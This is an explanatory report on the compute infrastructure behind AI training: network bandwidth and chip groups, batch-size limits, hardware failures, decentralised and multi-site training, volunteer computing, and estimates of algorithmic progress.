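Splitting each layer across chips produces much more traffic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula implies that each Llama 3 chip exchanged roughly 120 GB per step this way. That would have taken 2.4 seconds over the network between servers, a large part of a 6-second step. Nvidia's NVLink connections inside a server are about nine times as fast, which cuts the time to 0.3 seconds. Meta therefore kept each layer within one eight-chip server and used the slower network for the pipeline and the gradient exchange.

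Every large system has fast groups of chips joined by a slower network, and the newest systems have much larger groups. Nvidia connects 72 Rubin chips in a rack through switches, so that each can send data directly to any other. Google's TPU 8t pod has 9,600 chips. The speeds in the table below count one direction only. Nvidia's headline figure of 3.6 terabytes per second counts both directions, and we assume that ITPro's figure of 19.2 terabits per second for the TPU 8t does too. The speed between Rubin racks comes from Tom's Hardware.

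| | H100 server | Vera Rubin rack | TPU 8t pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the fast group | 8 | 72 | 9,600 |
| Speed per chip inside (terabits per second) | 3.6 | 14.4 | 9.6 |
| Speed per chip outside (terabits per second) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Memory in the group (terabytes) | 0.64 | 21 | 2,070 |

From the H100 to Rubin, links became four times as fast both inside and outside the fast group. Arithmetic per chip also became four times as fast at 16 bits and almost nine times as fast at 8 bits, so the links kept pace with arithmetic at 16 bits but fell well behind at 8. The main improvement in networking was that the fast group became nine times as large.

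The TPU pod's 9,600 chips are less closely connected than the 72 in a Rubin rack. Google arranges them in a torus, a three-dimensional grid where each chip links only to its neighbours and each row closes into a ring, so data for a distant chip has to pass through many others. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, calculate that data in a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips needs up to 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops, because the farthest chip is halfway round each ring. A 9,600-chip grid of 20 × 20 × 24 would need up to 32. The torus suits most training traffic, which runs between neighbours, but it slows down expert parallelism. Google uses a different layout for the TPU 8i, which mainly serves models and has pods of up to 1,152 chips. It fully connects the boards within each group of 32 chips and links the groups optically, which reduces the maximum from 16 hops to 7. Google claims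 up to 50% less delay on tasks with heavy communication.

Distance also adds delay outside the fast group. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Meta's network for more than 100,000 chips, a message to another rack takes 7 times as long as one within a rack, a message to another zone of the same building 15 times as long, and a message to a nearby building 30 times as long. The chips could also send 2.8 times as much data as the upper levels of this network can carry, down from 7 times in the network Meta used for Llama 3.

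Google's new Virgo network connects up to 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or 14 pods. It can carry 47 petabits per second between its two halves, about 350 gigabits per second for each chip. IT Brief, a trade news site, reports that Virgo has up to four times the bandwidth per chip of the previous generation and 40% less delay when traffic is light. Google claims "near-linear scaling" for up to a million chips. The 1,700 exaFLOP/s it quotes for 134,000 chips is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak 4-bit speed, so it is not evidence of how well a training run would scale.

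Larger groups of chips joined by fast links let engineers split layers among more chips and keep more experts on the same fast network. They also make it practical to serve larger models. A model with 10 trillion weights at 4 bits each takes up 5 terabytes of memory. It would use nearly all the memory in eight H100 servers, leaving almost no room for users' caches, but only a quarter of the memory in a Rubin rack.

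Spreading a model over more servers can slow it down. Si and colleagues measured how quickly Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, generated tokens on 4 and then 16 servers. With the original communication software and four experts per token, a decoding step took 48 milliseconds on 4 servers and 164 on 16. Much of the extra time was spent sending padding, because the software had to reserve space for the largest possible message before it knew how many tokens each expert would get. Meta's new software sent only the real data, and the step took 26 milliseconds on 4 servers and 27 on 16.

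### Limits on the number of useful chips

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes what happens when part of a task can't be divided. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and *N* chips divide the rest,

> speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

If 0.1% of the work is sequential, 1,000 chips are about 500 times as fast as one, and 100,000 chips are only 990 times as fast. The speedup can't reach 1,000, however many chips are added. Training is partly sequential because the layers have to run in order and each step needs the weights from the one before.

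Engineers can reduce the number of steps by processing a larger batch in each. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the weights, but at some point further accuracy hardly helps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from earlier research for the progress made in one step:

> progress = maximum progress / (1 + *n*/*b*)

Here *b* is the batch size and *n* is a measure of how noisy the gradients are. At *b* = *n*, the step makes half of the maximum progress. Doubling the batch raises that to two-thirds, so twice the computation yields a third more progress. The value *n* is called the critical batch size, and using batches much larger than this mostly wastes chips.

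When the batch size is fixed, adding chips also leaves each chip with less work. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384 for Llama 3 and kept the batch at 16 million tokens, the speed of each chip fell from 430 trillion operations per second to 400 trillion, so doubling the number of chips made training 1.86 times as fast.

The minimum time each layer takes sets an absolute limit on the size of a training run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model with 100 blocks, each with two matrix multiplications that run once forward and once backward, which makes 400 multiplications in sequence. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, however small it is, because starting a calculation and sending a message both take a few microseconds. A step therefore lasts at least 3.6 milliseconds, and a three-month run can fit about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the run can process 8.6×10^15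 tokens. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per weight, the largest model would have 4.3×10^14 weights. Training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight and token, which gives a limit of about 2×10^31 FLOP.

Utilisation would fall long before that. A matrix multiplication is like a block whose volume is the arithmetic and whose surface area is the data to move. If the block is cut into pieces with sides half as long, each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated the best possible way of splitting three-month runs across H100 servers. Above 2×10^28 FLOP, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. If NVLink-speed connections joined all the chips, that threshold would rise to 4×10^29 FLOP.

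The threshold is about 40 times the computation used to train Grok 4. If training compute grows 5× a year, the largest runs would reach it around the end of 2027. This date is very uncertain because it depends strongly on the batch size. The simulation assumes that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it grew with roughly the cube root, which would raise the threshold to 3×10^33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this optimistic. The range is too wide to establish that networks will stop the growth of training runs this decade, but the simulation does show that research on batch sizes could matter more than faster cables.

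### Breakdowns

The simulation leaves out breakdowns. A run of 2×10^28 FLOP would need nearly 6 million H100s for three months at the speeds Meta has achieved, and some of them would always be broken.

In ordinary synchronous training, one failed chip stops all the others. Operators then have to replace it, reconnect the chips, and reload the last saved version of the model. Llama 3's training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and 419 of those interruptions were unexpected, about one every three hours. Network switches and cables caused 8% of the unexpected interruptions, far fewer than faulty chips and their memory. Larger jobs fail more often, but reliability also varies widely between systems. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips. At the same failure rate per chip, Llama 3's training on 16,384 chips would have stopped about every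 half hour.

Meta has since measured larger runs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a job on about 32,000 chips spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3. At 100,000 chips, however, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery each time, which leaves only 44% of the time for training. Recovery also takes longer in a larger cluster. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

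The 44% may be too pessimistic. If servers failed at the same rate as in the 32,000-chip job, a 100,000-chip job would have a failure every 50 minutes, and synchronous training would make progress 80% of the time. Meta's estimate is based on almost three times as many failures, perhaps because such a large cluster has new hardware and a more complicated network.

Meta's remedy is to keep training the healthy copies of the model. In a test on 98,000 H100s in four buildings, engineers ran 12 copies of a model on 8,192 chips each and deliberately stopped one copy. The other 11 paused, removed it from the gradient exchange, and continued. The repaired copy then fetched the current weights from a healthy one and contributed zeros to the next exchange, which synchronised it with the others.

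By Meta's calculation, each failure now stops the whole run for 3 minutes and leaves it with 11 of its 12 copies for another 7. In an 18-minute cycle,

> useful time = (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The 3-minute figure appears to depend on two software fixes that Meta had not yet tested at full scale. Stalls in the test itself totalled almost 5 minutes, which would give about 72%. Skipping a copy's text for a while could harm the model, but Meta found no clear difference in the finished models in trials on 256 chips.

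Some faults don't stop the run. A defective chip can return wrong numbers without reporting an error, and the gradient exchange spreads them to every copy of the model. Meta attributed 37 interruptions of its 32,000-chip job to such corruption and similar numerical faults. It traced them to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 of the model's 2 trillion weights had jumped by more than 10 million. Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it was training Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

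The table shows how speed and useful time changed as runs grew. The figures for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and for Llama 3's useful time come second-hand from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

| Run | Chips | Utilisation while running | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | not given | 97% |
| ByteDance, MegaScale | 12,288 | 55% | not given |
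| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 38–41% | over 90% |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | not given | 95–97% |
| Meta, test of 2026 | 98,000 | about 45% if at 16 bits | 44%, or 80% with the new method (estimates) |

In the 98,000-chip test, each H100 performed about 450 trillion operations per second, slightly more than in Llama 3's training. Meta doesn't state the number format, and if it was 8 bits, utilisation was only about 23%. If it was 16 bits, a sixfold increase in the number of chips barely slowed each one as long as everything worked, and nearly all the loss at this size comes from breakdowns. At the failure rate of the 32,000-chip job, the 6 million H100s needed for 2×10^28 FLOP would have a failure every 53 seconds, so a run that large would have to tolerate failures however fast its network was.

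### The value and cost of a network

A network prevents the loss of capacity but adds almost none of its own. The switches in a Rubin rack can do some arithmetic, but only about 0.01% as much as the rack's chips. In the growth identities, the network's effect is part of utilisation, which can't exceed 100%. Better networks have mainly allowed developers to use more chips in one run without losing much utilisation. They also make some work possible, such as serving a model at a reasonable speed when it is too large for one server.

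Software recovers some of the loss without new cables. Nvidia's standard communication library copies data into a buffer before sending it, which occupies part of the chip that could be doing calculations. Si and colleagues removed this step and made other changes, which together shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%. Engineers training the Swiss model Apertus on up to 4,096 chips found that their system was sending many small messages. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that combining these messages reduced waiting and allowed more of the communication to happen during calculations.

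No reliable current figure exists for the share of AI spending that goes to networks. Companies rarely report it separately, and the price of a rack includes the links inside it. One can still work out how much a network is worth. Money spent on it is no longer available for chips, so with a fixed budget it pays for itself if

> network's share of the budget < 1 − (utilisation without it / utilisation with it)

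If a better network raises utilisation from 30% to 40%, a buyer could spend up to a quarter of the budget on it without losing effective capacity. If it raises utilisation only from 40% to 42%, the limit is about 5%. Fast connections across a whole building are therefore worth the most to the few developers that train the largest models, and add little for a company that serves models small enough for one rack.

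## Computing pooled across sites and the internet

Nearly all the world's computers can reach one another over the internet, so it is tempting to add up their speeds and treat the total as one enormous machine. For some work that sum is fair. If a task splits into pieces that need nothing from one another, every machine can work through its own pieces at its own pace, and a slow connection hardly matters. If the pieces have to keep exchanging results, the machines spend part of their time waiting. When calculation and exchange don't overlap,

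> share of time spent computing = compute time / (compute time + exchange time)

where both times cover one round, from one exchange to the next. If the share is close to 100%, the machines' speeds really do add up. If it is 1%, the sum overstates their useful speed a hundredfold.

### Volunteer computing

From 1999 to 2020, SETI@home used volunteers' home computers to search recordings, mostly from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, for signals from other civilisations. *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project divided the work. The software cut the radio band into 256 narrow strips and each strip into pieces 107 seconds long. Neighbouring pieces overlapped by about 20 seconds, so that a typical signal, lasting 13 seconds or less, always fell whole inside at least one piece. A volunteer's computer downloaded a piece, searched it and sent back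 a list of detections.

A piece contained about a million samples of 4 bits each, or half a megabyte. An ordinary processor typically took more than two hours to search it, and an Nvidia graphics chip about nine minutes. Even the graphics chip therefore needed less than 8 kilobits of data per second, which a dial-up modem could supply.

Between 2006 and 2020, the number of computers active in the project fell from 350,000 to 140,000, but their combined speed rose from about 100 trillion to 600 trillion operations per second because home computers, and above all their graphics chips, got faster. Over its lifetime, the project performed about 6×10^23 FLOP. The 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3 would perform that many operations in about a day, though in a shorter number format.

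Some SETI@home volunteers' machines returned wrong results because of overheating, software bugs or cheating. At first the project ran every piece of work on two computers and accepted only results that agreed, which halved its capacity. It later checked reliable computers only occasionally, and Korpela and colleagues report that the loss fell to a few percent. The search produced 12 billion detections, which the scientists narrowed to 100 candidates for further study, according to heise online's *SETI@home publishes results from 21 years of distributed computing*.

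In early 2020 Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, turned to the proteins of the new coronavirus and grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in less than three months. In April the project announced a speed of about 2.4×10^18 operations per second (Windows Central, *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer*, 2020), and this figure is still quoted. The project's scientists later published a lower peak of 1.01×10^18, from about 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million processor cores, in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021).

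The two figures come from different ways of counting. According to *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020), the project's website counted every processor that had returned work in the past 50 days, including machines whose owners had already left. Zimmerman and colleagues counted over only a three-day window and deliberately assumed slow chips. Even their figure is in "x86-equivalent" operations, which are the steps an ordinary processor would need to do the same work as a graphics chip. Counting the actual operations they assume per chip gives a peak of only about 0.5×10^18.

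About 2,500 of the H100s used to train Llama 3 together sustained 10^18 operations per second. Volunteers' computers did most of their arithmetic with more bits per number, so this comparison slightly understates their capacity, but the largest volunteer computing network in history would still be a small AI cluster today.

### Why these totals don't transfer to training

Folding@home's machines contacted the project's servers only at the start and end of a piece of work, which could be days apart. In ordinary training, the copies of a model have to exchange gradients after every step, often every few seconds. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that each exchange would take about eight days for a model with 671 billion weights on home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Training would require about 235,000 exchanges and last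 about 5,000 years.

Memory is another obstacle. A protein simulation fits on a home computer, but a model with 72 billion weights takes up 144 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and training needs room for extra data as well. Extra machines also stop helping once the batch passes the critical size. Folding@home could use its millionth computer about as well as its first, because there was always another simulation to run.

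### Training alone, then merging

Most large training runs over the internet build on DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), a method from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced it for groups of chips with poor connections between them. One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
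2. Each site trains alone for many ordinary steps, called inner steps. Its copy of the model drifts away from the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference sums up everything it learned in the round.
4. The sites average their differences and apply the average to the shared starting weights. This outer step also carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds, which is known as momentum.
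5. Every site copies the resulting weights and begins the next round.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and, after a round, is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another. The weight has fallen by 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. If the full average is subtracted from 1.00, without momentum, both sites start the next round at 0.92.

The saving comes from exchanging gradients less often. A model with 10 billion weights has a 40 GB gradient exchange, which takes 320 seconds on a 1 gigabit per second line. If the sites exchange only every 500 steps, the exchange averages 0.64 seconds per step. The table assumes one second of calculation per step.

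| Schedule on a 1-gigabit line | Exchange time per step | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 320 seconds | 0.3% |
| Every 500 steps | 0.64 seconds | 61% |
| Every 500 steps, with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 0.16 seconds | 86% |

Later versions of DiLoCo remove much of the remaining delay. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a schedule in which sites exchange different parts of the model at different times while they continue training. SparseLoCo, another version, sends only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues used it in *Covenant-72B* (2026) to train a large model with contributors who could join freely. Out of every 4,096 values, each contributor sent the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for the size of each and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 bits of a full 32-bit exchange.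 Each contributor added its unsent changes to the next round, so small changes that all pointed the same way were eventually sent.

A home computer can't hold a large model, even if it rarely exchanges results with others. Pluralis, a company that organises volunteers to train models, divides a model's layers among their computers, so each holds only one stage of a pipeline. The computers must exchange messages frequently, but slow connections hold back wider models less, because computation grows with the square of the model's width while message size grows only in proportion to it. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis also compresses the messages up to a hundredfold.

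### The loss in model quality

Averaging model copies that have diverged during training doesn't give the same model as training one copy throughout. Douillard and colleagues found that training across eight sites performed as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. From the later tests in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI infers that going from one site to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because models improve slowly with compute and a barely visible gap in test scores can be equivalent to losing a third of it.

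The cost increases with the number of sites. If every eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, then for *N* sites

> extra computation needed = 1.5^(log₈ *N*)

This gives 2.25 for 64 sites and about 6 for 10,000. The figure for 10,000 sites extrapolates far beyond anything researchers have tested, and different methods could do better or worse.

The loss seems tolerable at small numbers of sites, judging by finished models. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% against 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and better training text since then could easily hide a loss of the size Epoch AI estimates.

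### The largest models trained over the internet

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest training run over the internet so far. Up to 20 contributors took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so they were small data-centre operators rather than people with gaming PCs. They alternated 20 minutes of training with 70 seconds of exchanging and merging model updates, which kept them computing 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the company Prime Intellect, reached 82% with a model a seventh of the size.

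The contributors were strangers, so the system had to test their work. A program checked whether each update reduced the model's errors on a small sample of text, and whether it helped more on the text assigned to that contributor than on other text. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. It discarded the other 30% or so, including some good updates from contributors it kept in reserve.

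Pluralis's run came closer to the volunteer model. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors, most with consumer graphics chips on home or office connections, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days. The usual rule of six operations per weight and token gives a total of 2.6×10^22 FLOP, or an average of 7.5×10^15 per second. About 19 H100s running at the speed measured for Llama 3 would have matched that rate.

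For comparison, the table includes two models trained in data centres. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) describes Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University. Marin planned a three-month training run on 11 Nvidia racks for a model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion weights for each token. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest published estimate of training compute, at about 9.4×10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data. Many leading models have no estimate, so the real gap may be larger.

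| Model | Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-6 Astra used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (internet) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6×10^22 | 36,000 times as much |
| INTELLECT-1 (internet) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | 16,000 times as much |
| Consilience 40B, first run (internet) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | 3,300 times as much |
| Covenant-72B (internet) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | 2,000 times as much |
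| Marin 535B (11 racks, planned) | 535 billion | 18.75 trillion | 2.7×10^24 | 350 times as much |
| GPT-6 Astra (data centre) | not published | not published | 9.4×10^26 | |

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the computation used for training over the internet had grown about 20× a year since 2020, compared with 5× for frontier training, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. The trends have not held in 2026. Covenant-72B used only 1.6 times as much computation as the first Consilience run, while frontier training computation nearly doubled from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra. One university-led project with 11 racks planned to use more than five times as much computation as the largest internet run.

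### A company's own linked sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates community training over the internet from training across several data centres that belong to one company. The second has much better prospects because the company controls all the machines, doesn't need to check for cheating, and can lay its own fibre between sites. The company also has a strong motive to split training across sites, because few places can supply several gigawatts of power to a single site.

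Google already trains models across sites a short distance apart. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* reports that the company trained Gemini across multiple sites. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* describes three Google sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, that are about 15 miles apart, with a fourth about 50 miles away. Light in a fibre covers 15 miles in about a tenth of a millisecond. In a test with only about 3,000 chips, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart and kept over 96% of the speed of a single site.

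Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a far larger, hypothetical training run. A data centre would sit beside each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States that have 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre would connect the sites. Together the data centres would draw 10 gigawatts and perform about 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, roughly 50 times the computation of GPT-6 Astra. They would exchange full gradients after every step, so splitting the training across sites would not reduce the model's quality.

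The plan depends on how long each step lasts. With 2,000 trillion tokens of text and batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run has about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. The model has 72 trillion weights, and a fibre link of 6 petabits per second could send their 16-bit gradients in about 0.19 seconds. Signals take another 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the network, so each exchange takes about 0.22 seconds. Even if calculation stopped during every exchange, the run would lengthen by less than five days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings.

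Much of this depends on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolates from much smaller runs. With the 63 million tokens that DeepSeek used for its V3 model, a training step would last only 0.27 seconds, and the sites would spend 45% of their time waiting unless communication overlapped with computation. Cost isn't an obstacle in either case, though permits for fibre across many states could be hard to arrange.

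DeepMind has tested a way to train without such fast links. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes groups of chips that train independently and send their changes to a central program, which doesn't wait for all of them. NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training* reports that eight data centres needed 0.84 gigabits per second between them, compared with 198 for ordinary training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepMind trained a model with 12 billion weights in a real test across four US regions, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and matched ordinary training on standard benchmarks.

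The method may be more useful for tolerating failures than for saving bandwidth. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures, it maintained 88% efficiency, while ordinary training fell to 27%. A simulation is weaker evidence than an actual training run, but the 27% figure is plausible given that Meta expected 44% efficiency for ordinary training on 100,000 chips.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses for as long as they can get the power, since one site is simpler to build and run. Linking sites lets companies put new chips wherever the grid has spare capacity, though it doesn't add any chips itself. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the United States grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if data centres cut their power use for about 22 hours a year.

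### How much pooling adds

Consumer devices would add very little to the world's AI computing capacity. Pluralis's 330 contributors each delivered an average of about 23 trillion operations per second over the whole run. A million people with similar machines would have more than three times as many graphics chips as Folding@home had at its peak, but they would match only about 56,000 H100s, roughly 0.2% of the 30 million or so H100-equivalents running in September 2026.

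Epoch AI also compares internet training with Bitcoin, whose network uses about $30 billion of equipment. A training network with equipment worth that much could carry out a frontier training run. But Bitcoin's miners bought most of their equipment specifically to mine for profit. If a training network grew the same way, its participants would have to buy AI chips that other customers also want, which would change who owns the chips without adding much to the world's total.

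Spare hours in data centres are a larger source. Each percent of the world's running capacity is about 300,000 H100-equivalents, as much as the largest single data centres held at the end of 2025. There is no good public measure of how much capacity sits idle. If 10% does, and outsiders could use half of it, that would add 5% to capacity for independent work, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This is less than three weeks' growth in the world's stock of chips. For one training run spread over 100 sites, the quality loss would reduce the gain to about 2%. These figures are probably too high, because rising rents for AI chips in 2026 gave owners a strong reason to fill idle hours themselves.

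Inference is much easier to spread across sites. Each request is independent, and a prompt of 8,000 tokens takes up only tens of kilobytes, so a company can send it to any site that has a copy of the model. Experiments small enough to fit in one data centre are also easy to distribute. For these uses, which take up most of a developer's computing, the capacities of separate data centres already add up almost perfectly.

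Pooling doesn't extend to home computers, except for small models. BigScience's *Petals* lets volunteers split a large model among their graphics chips, but each token has to pass through all the machines in turn before the next can start. It produces at most 6 tokens per second for a model with 70 billion weights, compared with 32 for each user of a busy Vera Rubin rack.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its scored answers, makes some training easier to spread across sites. Many machines can generate answers independently, even with weights a few steps out of date, while a central group updates the model. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines in this way, and that generating the answers took four times as much computing as the updates. As developers rely more on this kind of training, a smaller share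 of their computing has to be in one place.

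## Training methods that need less computation

Better training methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given result. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2, an early language model. In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes attributes a factor of about 6 of the cost reduction to cheaper hardware. That leaves a factor of about 100 over seven years, or 1.9× a year, for methods, data and software.

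Other estimates of the yearly rate run from about 1.6× to 60×. Much of the spread arises because researchers measure different things.

### Two ways to measure it

Researchers can measure progress in training efficiency by choosing a test score and recording each time a new model reaches it with less training compute than any earlier model. Plotted against release dates on a logarithmic scale, these records form a falling line, and its slope is the rate of progress. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the compute. A tenfold reduction in that time is a rate of about 40× a year.

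A trend based on two models is unreliable, though, and most trends of this kind are based on only a handful. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a reduction of 5^12, or about 240 million, times. The estimated rate also depends on the score chosen. In Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed to recognise 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, a rate of 2.9× a year, while the compute needed for 88% on the same test halved every 0.67 months, or about 250,000× a year.

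The other method fits a formula to all the models at once, such as

> ability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the value of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods, which rises over time. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer needs exp(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute for the same ability. This approach uses far more data than fitting a line through a few record holders, but its estimate will be wrong if the formula is wrong. Compute and methods have also improved together, so the data hardly show which of them produced the gains.

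### Estimates from past models

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The interval runs from 1.8× to 6.3× a year, in line with the 2–6× that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes from a 2024 study. With updated data, the interval widened to 1.5–64×. The estimate covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

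Parker Whitfill raised a more basic problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). Developers choose how much text to train on, and their choices may be related to how good their methods are. In such data, extra text can look less useful than it is in controlled experiments, so the formula attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that this overstates progress about ninefold on a logarithmic scale, which would reduce growth of 3× a year to 1.13×. The correction is rough, but it shows that estimates of progress depend heavily on the statistical method.

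A newer, larger dataset gives a figure close to the old one. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and separated progress shared by the whole field from each developer's own advantage. Shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between their first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart, or roughly 3.4× a year. Developers differed by more than that, up to 61-fold, and even within one company, some models were 41 times as efficient as others. Any single figure for the efficiency of methods in 2025 is therefore an average over a very wide range.

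Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tackled the problem that tests become too easy within a year or two. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of ability. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, since these share a training recipe. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so

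> exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6× a year

The result depends heavily on *k*, which is estimated from only 12 models, four from each of three Llama generations. The first two generations give 5× and 4× a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher applied the fixed-ability method to models from 2023 to 2025, at a series of thresholds on an index of ten tests. The median rate across thresholds was 16× a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement was 57×.

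One critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove this result. Many people think their developers used large amounts of compute to make up for weak methods. An inefficient model distorts the estimate when it is the first to reach a score, because the next model then looks like a breakthrough. Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the thresholds, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. When Scher recalculated without the two models, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the objection had been wrong.

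The estimate has other weaknesses. Rates at individual thresholds ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, and newer models have had more training aimed at the tests. Many of them also "reason" at length before answering, which shifts computation from training to inference. Scher's forecast for the following year was 20×, lower than the average, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Scher also notes that these rates describe catching up, not progress at the frontier. Once a strong model exists, other developers know that its abilities are possible, and they can copy them with less compute through distillation (training small models on its outputs). Mertens and colleagues find the same contrast. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on a hard exam-style test fell 50-fold in about two years, or nearly 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included. Yet they attribute 80–90% of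 the best models' performance to the amount of compute. When effective compute is used to estimate what leading developers can build, the frontier rate is therefore the right one to use, not Scher's 16–60×.

Prices offer another measure of efficiency, though for inference rather than training. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of running a whole test at a fixed score, so that models with cheap tokens but long answers gained no advantage. For the best-value models, the cost fell 5× to 10× a year. When they kept only open-weight models, which carry little profit margin because anyone can serve them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, the decline was about 3× a year. This figure includes better serving software, and it doesn't show that training became cheaper at the same rate. Byrnes thinks most of it comes from distillation of ever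 better large models.

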